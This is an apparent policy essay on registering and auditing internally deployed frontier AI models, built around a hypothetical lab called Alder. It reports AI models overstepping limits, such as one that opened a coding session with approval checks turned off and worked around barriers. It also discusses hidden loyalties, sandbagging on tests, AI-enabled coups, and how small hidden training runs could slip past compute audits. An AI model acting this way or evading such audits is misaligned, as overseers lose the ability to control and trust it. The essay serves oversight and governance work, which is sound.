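These gaps are short enough that a quarterly report on internal use could first cover a model after its announcement. If a lab reports every 91 days, the chance that a reporting date falls within a 42-day gap is 42/91, or about 46%, and for a three-week gap it is 23%. Delaney and colleagues want an update within 14 days if a new internal system invalidates the lab's safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe). For Mythos Preview, a report on that timetable would have been due four weeks before the announcement.

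A lab may also put a model into wide internal use before anyone outside has tested it. In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked labs whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One lab said before and another said after. A third had finished only the tests for cyberattacks, scheming and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested). One lab also said it had no formal requirements for managing the risks of internal deployment. Practice may have improved since. Charnock and colleagues report, for example, that Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it made Mythos Preview widely available to staff.

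A deployment record should therefore begin on the first day of use and include the deployment's own test status. If Alder waited for the safety tests before opening a record, the registry would omit the weeks of greatest uncertainty.

### Models without a public name

Labs have disclosed problems with internal models without naming the models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company paused internal use of a model that can work alone for very long periods. It identifies the model only as the "internal general-purpose model" that had disproved a mathematical conjecture about two months earlier.

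That description covers more than one version of the model. After the pause, OpenAI trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, added monitoring that can stop a session, and restored access for a limited group. Both the weights and the safeguards had changed, so a registry should list two sets of weights and two deployments, with the dates of the pause and the restart. With a single entry, staff could mistake the later model's test results for evidence about the one that misbehaved.

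OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying sessions in which the model had done something it shouldn't, but acknowledged that it could not recreate the original environments perfectly. Alder could make such replays more faithful by saving the tools, permissions and settings of each important deployment in its record. In one replayed session, the model opened a second session of OpenAI's coding tool with approval checks turned off, although the task did not require this. No employee had set up the second session, so nobody would have thought to register it. Alder's software could link any session an agent starts to the agent's record, and refuse to give the new session wider permissions than the agent has.

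On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names two, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, and calls the third "an internal research test model". Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) adds that the third was not intended for general release. The two named models have public system cards, but the public has no way to look up the third. If Anthropic later sold a descendant of it, customers would be unable to connect that model with the incident.

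The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. Staff who search that far back need to know which weights and safeguards each run used. In this case, the models had been through safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, a combination that matched neither the public products nor the helpful-only versions.

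Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had also misunderstood each other about the test environment, and both wrongly believed the models had no internet access. A deployment record filled in from the test plan would have listed "internet access: none", and nobody would have corrected it until July. Alder's permissions field should therefore show who last checked the real connections, and when. The case is also a reason to record tests in which a model can act on other computers, as well as the tools that staff use for daily work.

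Labs sometimes name models before release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI warned that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. A company that wants to keep a project's name private could publish a registry identifier instead. If the model later went on sale, its system card could carry the same identifier, and the card for any descendant could cite it.

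### What labs must report about internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers internal use separately from the public report it requires at release. It requires developers with over $500 million in revenue to explain in a safety framework how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how they review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", a phrase the law does not define.

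The same developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set in writing. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

This duty covers only models above the law's compute threshold. At Alder, it would cover the research agent, the helpful-only version and the team fine-tune, because the compute count includes the base model's training. It would also cover the abandoned successor as soon as staff began using it. It would not cover Alder Mini, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even though Alder Mini monitors the research agent. Nor would it cover the 60% checkpoint if a team built a tool on it.

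The law also requires a summary of risk assessments, not a list of models or uses. Alder could send one document about its internal AI as a whole and never mention that a team had connected the public assistant to its training code. A careful official might ask about such a connection, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

Outsiders won't see the summaries. In response to opponents, lawmakers removed assessments of internally used models from the bill's public disclosure requirements, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff who need them. Labs should find it easier to be specific because competitors can't read what they file.

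New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, according to Charnock and colleagues. Delaney and colleagues describe the Act's text as substantially identical to California's, so one set of deployment records should serve both states.

In Europe, the voluntary code of practice comes closest to requiring information about individual uses. A company that signs it must describe how its model has been and is expected to be used, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The code's definition of "use" includes use by the company itself. Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act does not explicitly settle whether it covers internal use.

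In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU to see whether they might already cover internal deployment. In most of them, "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and a few definitions explicitly included internal use. A court or regulator might not accept the broader reading. California's SB 53, passed later that year, defines "deploy" in a way that rules it out, so the law covers internal use only where it mentions it separately.

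The same tool at Alder could therefore count as a deployment under one law but not another. Alder would do better to adopt its own definition of "internal deployment" and add a field for the legal duties that apply to each record.

### Who picks the most capable internal model?

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covered each company's internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, whereas outside assessments normally focus on one model at the time of its release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments of this kind are much more promising for risks from misaligned models.

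Each company gave METR access to its "most capable internal model(s) at the time of assessment". The executive summary of METR's report does not define "most capable" or describe any check by METR against a full list of a company's models. The companies supplied the models, so they effectively chose which ones METR examined.

At Alder, at least three models could be called the most capable. The research agent is the best at AI research and has the most tools, while the helpful-only version will attempt tasks that the others refuse. The abandoned successor may have the lowest loss, but nobody uses it. METR was studying agents in use, so a company could reasonably leave out weights in storage. It is harder to say whether a helpful-only version that testers load four times a year should count.

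The answer can also change during an assessment. Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic on the ninth day of METR's 29-day window, and in April Anthropic announced it as its most capable model to date. If the early version was already stronger than Claude Opus 4.6, an answer from Anthropic that was correct on 20 February was out of date by the end of the month. The summary does not name the models that METR received.

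METR had some protection against a poor choice. The companies gave it non-public information about how they used AI internally and how fast their models were improving, so METR might have questioned a model that fell well below the trend. But any company could ask for redactions, or withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability" and wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors. It tentatively plans a similar exercise in late 2026.

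Deployment records would help the assessor choose a model. On any given date, Alder could list every model in internal use with its test results and permissions, and the assessor could ask for a particular one. The assessor might prefer a weaker model if it had wider access.

### Which uses need a record?

The three papers on internal deployment define it differently. Stix and colleagues include systems available only within the developing company, and concentrate on highly advanced ones. They leave out most small specialised models as unlikely to cause severe harm, but mention models that monitor other AI systems as a possible exception. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model as one that does "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the public can also use it. Delaney and colleagues cover unreleased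 models, and released ones that have enhanced abilities, wider access or weaker safety filters inside the company. They want reports to concentrate on systems riskier than anything the developer has made public.

The table applies the three approaches to five uses at Alder.

| Use at Alder | Available only inside the company (Stix) | Privileged work (Charnock) | Riskier than public systems (Delaney) |
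|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chat with the public assistant | No | No | No |
| Public assistant approves changes to training code | Unclear; the weights are public but this system is not | Yes | Probably, because of its wider access |
| Research agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alder Mini monitors the research agent | Unclear; a small model, but a monitor | Probably | Only as part of the research agent's assessment |
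| Helpful-only version in a weapons test | Yes | Unclear; it is the subject of the test | Yes |

The approach of Charnock and colleagues is the best starting point for a registry, because it catches the second and fourth uses, which a list of unreleased or unusually strong models could easily miss. It should also cover helpful-only versions and other models with reduced safeguards, which can be dangerous in an ordinary chat window.

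Neither of the 2026 papers calls for a lab to report every use. Delaney and colleagues would let a lab report on its highest-risk model, with a note explaining why the same argument covers similar models. Charnock and colleagues considered asking for the number of active deployments and how long each had been running, but gave this lower priority than tasks, degree of autonomy and monitoring.

Those limits are sensible for a report, but the lab still needs the longer list to write it. Alder cannot identify its highest-risk deployment without knowing about the others. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, from "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of internally deployed models. One of their four priority questions is what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Alder could answer that only if it knew every deployment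 that can make such changes.

A complete list would take a lot of staff time to maintain, though. Suppose Alder has 2,000 staff and each has set up ten small tools, such as a prompt that summarises meetings. That makes 20,000 records. If each takes 15 minutes a quarter to keep current, the total is 5,000 hours a quarter, or about ten people working full time. Staff would probably copy old answers forward, and the records would soon be wrong.

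A threshold based on permissions works better than one based on the number of users, because it reflects how much damage a deployment could do and Alder's computers already have to grant the permissions. A user threshold is easy to apply, but it would include the chat service, with 2,000 users, and miss a tool that lets three engineers change training code. Autonomy matters as well, because an agent that works for a day can do more than one that stops after each answer, even with the same permissions. In OpenAI's tests, earlier models gave up when they hit a barrier, but the long-running model spent an hour finding a way around one.

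Alder could require a full record if a deployment meets any of these conditions:

- It can change training code, training data, evaluations, weights or live products.
- It can reach the internet or another organisation's computers.
- It runs for more than an hour without human direction.
- It has weaker safeguards than the public version, or runs on weights that Alder has not released.
- It monitors or approves the work of another model.

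All other uses of a model could share a single record with a head count. If 300 of the 20,000 tools met a condition and each took two hours of work a quarter, the total would be 600 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Alder could enforce most of the rule automatically by refusing to issue permissions to any tool without a record. The one-hour limit is arbitrary, and Alder should adjust it as it learns how its agents behave.

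Delaney and colleagues would not require a new report when a lab adds one tool, fixes a bug or edits a system prompt, but they warn that such changes can add up to a much riskier system. Suppose the research agent can read code in January, then gains the ability to run experiments in February, edit configuration files in March and start large training jobs in April. Each step looks minor, but by April the agent could launch a training run with settings that nobody had reviewed.

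Alder should log each change as a dated line in the deployment record. At every quarterly review, staff should compare the agent with the version they last assessed in full, not with last month's version. Charnock and colleagues would also have labs report any new use on privileged work, even if the lab thinks its existing safety case covers the risk. Doing this in an internal registry takes little work, because the record already exists and the team only has to add the new task.

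## Which gaps would leave a capable model unrecorded?

The capable models most likely to go unrecorded are small variants of a listed model and copies that partners or governments run on their own computers. A lab would find it much harder to overlook a large training run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks and involves many staff. Gaps have six main causes. A registry's rules may exclude research models, exempt models trained with little compute, or not require an entry until release. An entry may lapse when the model's status changes, too few people may know about a project, or someone outside the lab may hold the weights.

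### Why a missing entry could be dangerous

The most serious argument for a complete registry comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. People who take power illegally have always needed helpers, such as soldiers to hold buildings and officials to carry out orders, and those helpers can refuse. AI that could do their work would remove this check. The argument depends on AI that beats top human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, which was far beyond the systems of April 2025.

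Exclusive access is part of the danger. Labs will probably keep their most dangerous systems from the public, and perhaps from most of their own staff, but a chief executive could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use. If AI takes over the research, even fewer people will need access, and the leaders could then hide how capable their systems were. When Forethought published its report, no law required labs to disclose publicly the capabilities of models they used only internally. California now requires labs to submit summaries of the risks from internal use, but these are confidential.

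A hidden loyalty, like the one Lamerton and Roger planted in small models, is the other danger for a registry. A model with such a loyalty could pass it on to the successors it helped build. The person it served could also tell it to do badly on tests, so a registry might list the model but understate what it can do.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar illustrate their argument with invented scenarios. Most of them would still work if the registry listed every model.

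| Scenario | Would a complete registry prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A head of state openly pushes for military robots that obey him | No; everyone knows about the robots |
| Officials keep the strongest hacking system to themselves and use it against military AI | No, but an entry showing who had access could warn others |
| A head of state uses a private AI workforce to win elections and weaken the courts and legislature | No, but the same warning would help |
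| A company automates its factories, and its chief executive orders the robots to build weapons | No; the factories are in plain view |
| A project leader has AI plant a hidden loyalty in every later system | Not by itself; the models are listed, but the loyalty is not |
| A small group uses a far stronger model than anyone else knows about | Possibly, if outsiders can read the entry and its test results are honest |

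Only the last scenario depends on a missing or false entry. In the others, leaving out the model would mainly deny other people time to react. This is a weaker claim than saying that unlisted models make coups possible, but it still justifies keeping the list complete.

Guarding against a hidden loyalty requires a complete history of each model as well as a complete list of models. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that the staff who shape a model's personality could add a last stage of training and not report it. Forethought recommends hashing the weights right after training and saving the hash in several safe places, so that people can check later for tampering. The hash would not help if the loyalty was already there when it was made, so Forethought also wants auditors to see the training data and code.

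### Who should see the list

A complete registry would do little against misuse planned by the chief executive if only the chief executive could read it. Forethought therefore wants labs to share what their models can do, including models used only inside the lab, and who is using AI, for what and with how much compute. It also wants them to share their safeguards, risk assessments and the documents that describe how each model should behave.

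Ideally, the public would see all of this. If publishing something would endanger security or expose trade secrets, the lab should share it instead with many of its employees, government officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to check that the information was accurate and the redactions reasonable. Staff would need secure channels for reporting problems and protection from retaliation.

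Alder could apply this without showing everyone the whole registry. Far more people should be able to see that an entry exists than can see its contents. A legislator needs to know that Alder has a model much stronger than any it sells, and roughly what that model can do, but not where the weights are stored. Alder's security staff need to know where the weights are, and its board needs to know who has unmonitored access.

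### Rules that leave models out

A registry that excludes research models, as the EU's AI Act does for models that have not reached the market, can miss a lab's strongest model. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which draws on an Axios investigation, an unreleased research version of Claude reportedly helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Whether or not the proofs hold up, a registry without research models would have had no entry for either system. Alder should record "research" in the purpose field and never treat it as a reason to leave a model out.

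Compute thresholds can miss derivatives made with little compute. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes Alder Mini, and a threshold that works for new training runs can miss fine-tunes. Suppose an Alder engineer fine-tunes the public assistant on 100 million tokens. The run takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸, or 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the European Commission's shortcut. That is about 1/3,300 of the 10²⁴ FLOP that earlier seemed a sensible minimum for recording a run. Alder's whole cluster could do it in about 16 seconds. It would cost about $560 on chips that run at 30% of full speed and cost $2 an hour.

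A small training job on the weights of a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model that has nearly all the original's ability and might have lost the ability to refuse. Alder should therefore apply its compute minimum only to models that start from random weights. A model made from a listed model's weights should get an entry, however little compute the job used. So should a student model that starts from random weights but learns mainly from a listed model's answers.

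Registration at release leaves out models that a lab keeps for itself. American officials have focused mostly on releases. In June 2026, the Trump administration set up nominally voluntary reviews of new releases, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The same month, it asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" during a preview, according to a Reuters report by Babu that cites The Information. This gave officials unusually close control over who outside OpenAI could use the model, but the reviews would not cover a model that OpenAI never offered to outsiders.

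A registry that lists models only from release would omit any model that a lab kept for internal use because its staff considered it too dangerous to sell. This is no longer a remote possibility. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that more than two dozen sources saw a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), a Hong Kong account of the Axios story, adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use or open them only for certain kinds of work, such as science and mathematics. Neither has announced such a decision.

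IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI now assesses safety at several stages of development instead of waiting for a launch, according to unwire.hk. Alder should likewise open a registry entry at the start of each large run, so that a model is recorded even if it never launches.

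### "Retired" models that are still running

A model can also go unrecorded if staff remove its entry when they retire the product or abandon the project. They should keep the entry because the model may still be used. OpenAI, for example, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but hopes to reuse its base model.

The American military's attempt to stop using Claude shows how long a model can keep running after a decision to remove it. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. In February 2026 it said it would remove Anthropic's products by the end of August, according to Kurir's *AI kompanija rekla „ne“ Pentagonu*. But in late September, sources still described Claude as part of some military systems.

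Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic* reports that analysts were using Claude for intelligence work and in operations related to Iran, citing sources who spoke to the BBC, including former officials and contractors. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a platform operated by Palantir, and one researcher told the BBC that such deep integration makes a model slow and difficult to remove. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the Pentagon confirmed in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

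A customer's inventory that marked Claude as removed on the planned date would have been wrong for about a month. Alder could make the same mistake when it withdraws the public assistant. Its registry should keep a separate status for each place where a model runs, and staff should enter "retired" only after checking that the model has stopped running there.

### Projects that only a few people know about

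In 2025, press reports described a system at OpenAI called "information tenting", under which staff could see a project only if the company had cleared them for it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the system separated teams' code, data and even conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, which relies on the Financial Times, gives the example of the reasoning model o1, codenamed Strawberry. Only people with access to the project could discuss it with the team building it.

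OpenAI had a respectable reason for restricting access, since it wanted to stop rivals and foreign governments from stealing its work. Some staff found the restrictions hard to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which adds that the company later refined the approach. None of the reports suggests that o1 was missing from OpenAI's internal list. But if colleagues without access cannot know that a project exists, they cannot notice that its entry is missing.

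Abolishing such walls would be a mistake, because they also protect against insiders. Forethought recommends dividing model development among teams so that no one person controls every stage. Davidson told Filan that the people who train a model should not be able to see the tests that other staff will use to check it. A registry can keep this protection by granting permission to know about a model separately from permission to change it.

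Alder could give a secret project a registry entry with a meaningless codename, its start date, its compute and the name of the executive responsible. Security staff, the safety team and at least two board members could see the entry, but only people working on the project could see its method and results. The project's chips would appear in Alder's computing records even if it had no entry. Nobody, including the chief executive, should be able to exempt a project from registration.

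### Versions that partners and governments hold

Some models go to customers who cannot discuss them. Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models in June 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), which cites a person familiar with the product as saying the models can work in top-secret settings. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes them as a custom set available only to people who work in classified environments. According to Anthropic, they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at handling intelligence documents and certain languages.

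Anthropic said the models had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other Claude models, but did not say in its announcement whether they have their own weights. If they do, they need their own weights entry. Otherwise, a deployment record would be enough. Either way, staff would need to know which refusal tests apply, because Anthropic deliberately changed how the models refuse.

Governments may also ask for changes that a lab would not make for anyone else. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the prototypes built under these contracts became the basis of tools on classified networks, citing more than 400 pages of contract documents that Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial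 Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one document asked OpenAI for a version with "minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then told Biddle a few hours later to disregard the confirmation. Outsiders therefore can't tell what the Pentagon received. Alder's entry for a government version should link to the signed contract and record the refusal rate that staff measured before delivery, so nobody has to reconstruct the terms from drafts.

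TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* describes two other specialised products for military users, ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which the Pentagon adopted in September 2026. A third company may also come between the lab and the user. Anthropic has described how partners such as Palantir build Claude into work on classified networks, which a lab's monitoring may not cover.

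Alder should create the entry before a version leaves its control, and record the holder, the hash, the safeguards and the responsible person at Alder. The contract should require the holder to report further training, new copies and deletion. If secrecy rules prevent Alder from keeping details on ordinary computers, the main registry can hold an identifier and the name of a cleared employee who keeps the rest. An entry that reads "modified by the customer, details unknown" is still useful, because staff will know from it not to rely on the old test results.

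### Could anyone really hide a capable model?

A sceptic can fairly object that secrets of this size do not last. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, a lot of money, and many people to build and repair the system. Staff move between companies and talk to journalists, and rivals watch one another closely. Davidson himself accepts much of this, and told Filan that people in labs are part of wider society and will talk about really notable things. Anyone who planted a hidden loyalty would also have to worry about training records, colleagues running their own tests, and stored weights that someone might examine years later with better methods.

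The Axios report supports the sceptic. More than two dozen people described models that their companies had not released, and some of them criticised their own leaders. The Financial Times even learned the rules of OpenAI's tents. But both cases involved matters that many employees knew about, and we never hear about the secrets that people keep. The sources also revealed only general facts about the unreleased models, far less than an outsider would need to check a list.

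A project is much more likely to leak when many people know about it. Suppose each of them has an independent 1% chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If 1,000 people know, a leak within the year is almost certain. If 100 know, the chance is 63%, and if five know, it is about 5%. The 1% is a guess, and a leader who chose the five for their loyalty would probably face a lower risk. Still, experience with large training runs is a poor guide to whether a fine-tune that one engineer made for $560 would leak.

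A short fine-tune can remove refusals, plant a hidden loyalty or improve a model at a narrow task, but it will rarely produce something far more capable than its parent. Longer post-training can add much more ability, but it needs more chips and usually more people. A secret group would also need chips to run its model at scale. So for now, probably nobody could easily hide a model much stronger than everything in the registry. The main risk from small unrecorded derivatives is that they lack safeguards or have hidden loyalties.

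Automation could weaken the sceptic's case, since Forethought expects AI to replace many of the researchers who would otherwise know what a lab was training. unwire.hk reports that the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI have made major advances in AI research and other fields, which is evidence of ability but doesn't show that either lab runs large projects without human staff. A more immediate problem, which requires no conspiracy, is that an agent with permission to start training jobs could create a variant that no person had asked for, much as OpenAI's long-running model opened a coding session that no employee had set up.

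Alder could guard against both by requiring two named people from different teams on every entry for a large run or a model with reduced safeguards. An agent could start a job but not be its owner. The registry could also count the people with access to each project and alert the board if a large run had fewer than, say, ten. That threshold is arbitrary, but tracking the count would show whether automation was removing the witnesses the sceptic relies on.

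The harder objection is that a lab's leaders could misuse a model that everyone knows about. A chief executive with unmonitored access to a listed model doesn't need an unlisted one. Davidson also told Filan that a president could act in plain sight by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whether through government or a company, at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up". A registry can do nothing about the routes through government. Alder's board can use it to see that an executive has unmonitored access, provided the deployment record is accurate, and can act on this only if it has the power to withdraw that access.

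## How can an auditor check that the registry is complete?

To find models missing from a registry, an auditor has to start from records that the model teams don't write, such as chip usage, storage and bills, and look for activity that no entry explains. Picking entries and inspecting the models they describe can show whether those entries are accurate, but it will never turn up a model that has no entry. Checking the outside records at Alder would probably expose an unrecorded large training run but could easily miss a small fine-tune. Outside auditors would also need access that no current law or public commitment clearly gives them.

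### How accountants look for missing items

When a company publishes its accounts, its managers make several claims, which auditors call assertions. Two of these are existence, meaning that everything in the accounts is real, and completeness, meaning that nothing is missing. To test existence, an auditor picks a sale from the ledger and looks for its delivery note. To test completeness, the auditor picks a delivery note and looks for the sale in the ledger.

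An auditor can't find missing entries by sampling from the registry, because the sample can only contain items that are already in it. Suppose Alder has 100 sets of weights that belong in its registry, and 95 of them have entries. An auditor could inspect all 95, find no errors and learn nothing about the other five. If the auditor instead drew 20 of the 100 sets at random from Alder's storage system and looked each one up in the registry, they would have a 68% chance of finding at least one with no entry.

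Auditors have the most practice finding missing debts, because a company looks healthier if it leaves out bills it owes. They check whether any payments made in the weeks after the financial year ended settled a bill from that year. They also write directly to banks and suppliers, so that the answers don't pass through the company. At Alder, an auditor could use January's cloud invoices to look for training in December, and ask the cloud companies to confirm how many chips Alder rented.

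An auditor can also look for gaps in numbered documents. If Alder's scheduler numbered all its jobs in sequence, an auditor who found job 4,117 followed by job 4,119 would know to ask what happened to job 4,118.

### How nuclear inspectors balance the books

Nuclear inspectors have a harder version of the same problem, because they are looking for a few missing kilograms of a material that a plant handles by the tonne. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a balance:

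MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF stands for material unaccounted for. PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that a physical count finds at the end. If a store starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg, and the final count finds 516 kg, the MUF is 4 kg.

If 4 kg of plutonium is missing from a plant's accounts, the cause might be theft or a measuring error. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb, and large plants can't always measure that finely. If a plant separates 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on seals, cameras and samples that they take themselves.

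For computing, PB and PE are both zero because unused chip hours can't be stored, so the formula reduces to the hours available minus the hours explained. But an auditor can't recount last quarter's hours the way an inspector can reweigh plutonium, so Alder would have to log them as they happen, in a form that staff can't edit later.

The formula works poorly for weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A theft of 4 kg of plutonium would leave the store 4 kg short, but Alder's storage balance would show no shortfall if a thief copied the public assistant's weights. To detect copying, the auditor needs a log of who read each weight file and where the data went.

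### Records that the model teams do not write

Alder's data-centre staff log the jobs on each chip, its storage staff manage the files, and its finance staff pay the bills. The table shows how an auditor could use their records, along with the logs of the servers that run models.

| Records | What the auditor compares | What this would reveal at Alder | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered compute | Hours on each chip with the runs in the registry | A large training run with no entry | Small fine-tunes, jobs with false labels, training on other companies' chips |
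| Stored weights | Hash of every large file with the hashes in the registry | The helpful-only version, the abandoned successor and forgotten copies | Deleted or encrypted files, small adapters, copies that partners hold |
| Serving logs | Weights loaded on each server with the deployment records | The research agent, the quantised copy, and the team fine-tune if anyone uses it | Weights that nobody has loaded, models that run outside the serving system |
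| Cloud bills | Invoices and contracts with the compute log | Training or storage on rented computers | Free credits, computers that a partner or government pays for |

Some records can reveal models that others miss. Alder's successor no longer uses any chips, so it would not appear in this quarter's compute log, but its weights take up terabytes of storage. If Alder had deleted the weights, the compute log from the months when the model was training would still show the run. The auditor therefore needs logs that go back several years.

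A storage scan would produce many mismatches with innocent causes, such as re-saved files, but the auditor could resolve most of them with the hashing and lineage methods described earlier. Suppose a scan finds 5,000 sets of weights over 100 gigabytes, and software matches 4,950 of them to a registry entry or a run's log. Examining the remaining 50 at half a day each would take the auditor 25 days.

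If one executive controls the data centres, storage and finance, these records aren't independent, because that person could have all of them altered. The cloud companies, chip suppliers and electricity company keep their own copies of some of the figures, so the auditor should get at least the totals from them.

### A balance for 90 days of compute

Suppose Alder has doubled its cluster since it trained its main model and now has 100,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and averages 40% of that. Over 90 days, the cluster performs:

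100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The balance is safer in chip-hours, because the scheduler records those directly, whereas the number of operations depends on how efficiently each job ran. If the balance were done in operations, the European Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates would be about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP here, enough to hide nine runs at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. In chip-hours, the cluster's capacity is 100,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours, or 216 million.

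| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training the next large model | 108.0 | Scheduler log, matched to a registry entry |
| Other registered training | 30.0 | Scheduler log, matched to registry entries |
| Experiments too small for an entry | 25.0 | Scheduler log |
| Serving customers | 35.0 | Serving logs |
| Staff use of models | 6.0 | Serving logs and deployment records |
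| Idle or under repair | 7.7 | Data-centre records |
| Unexplained | 4.3 | What is left |

The unexplained compute is 2% of the total, equal to 2,000 chips running for the whole quarter. At the cluster's average speed, that is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model trained from scratch with that much compute would be below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and far below the American threshold of 10²⁶. It would still have used about 60 times the 10²³ FLOP that the European Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model.

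The gap may be harmless, since jobs crash without closing their log entries and technicians take chips out of service without telling anyone. An electricity bill wouldn't show whether the missing chips were running. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the site uses 140 megawatts, and a hot week could easily change that by more than the 2.8 megawatts those chips would draw. The auditor would have to look at individual chips.

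### How small a run could the auditor catch?

The smallest hidden run an auditor can reliably catch depends on how large the ordinary errors are. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 1% of total compute, and the auditor investigates any gap above 1.65%. Errors alone would then cause a false alarm about 5% of the time. For the auditor to catch a hidden run 95% of the time, the run would have to use twice that threshold, or 3.3% of total compute.

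| Standard deviation of the errors | Smallest run the auditor would catch 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 0.1% | About 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 0.01% | About 10²³ FLOP |

An accuracy of 1% would therefore be only just enough to catch runs at the EU's systemic-risk threshold. To catch runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the minimum size suggested earlier for requiring an entry, Alder would need to account for 99.9% of its chip-hours. This is more realistic than for plutonium, because computers count hours exactly and most of the error comes from sloppy labelling that Alder could fix.

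Adding up several quarters also helps. If somebody took 2% of the cluster every quarter for a year, the gaps would add up to 8% of one quarter's total. Random errors partly cancel, so their standard deviation over the year would be 2% of one quarter's total. The total gap would therefore be four standard deviations, up from two in a single quarter, which is very unlikely to be chance. By then, the hidden project would have used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the EU threshold.

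### What fits inside the gap

Post-training can use so little compute that the errors hide it. Epoch AI's range for early reasoning models runs from 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. At 1%, a job on Alder's main model would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so four would fit in the unexplained 2%. At 30%, a single job would take about 14% of the quarter's compute, which nobody could miss. About 20,000 jobs the size of the public assistant's $560 fine-tune, which took 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would fit in the unexplained 2%.

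The legal thresholds are falsely reassuring here. A job of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below all but the smallest of them, but its compute counts towards the main model's total, so the result would be a frontier model. An auditor using the compute balance couldn't distinguish that job from a few crashed ones.

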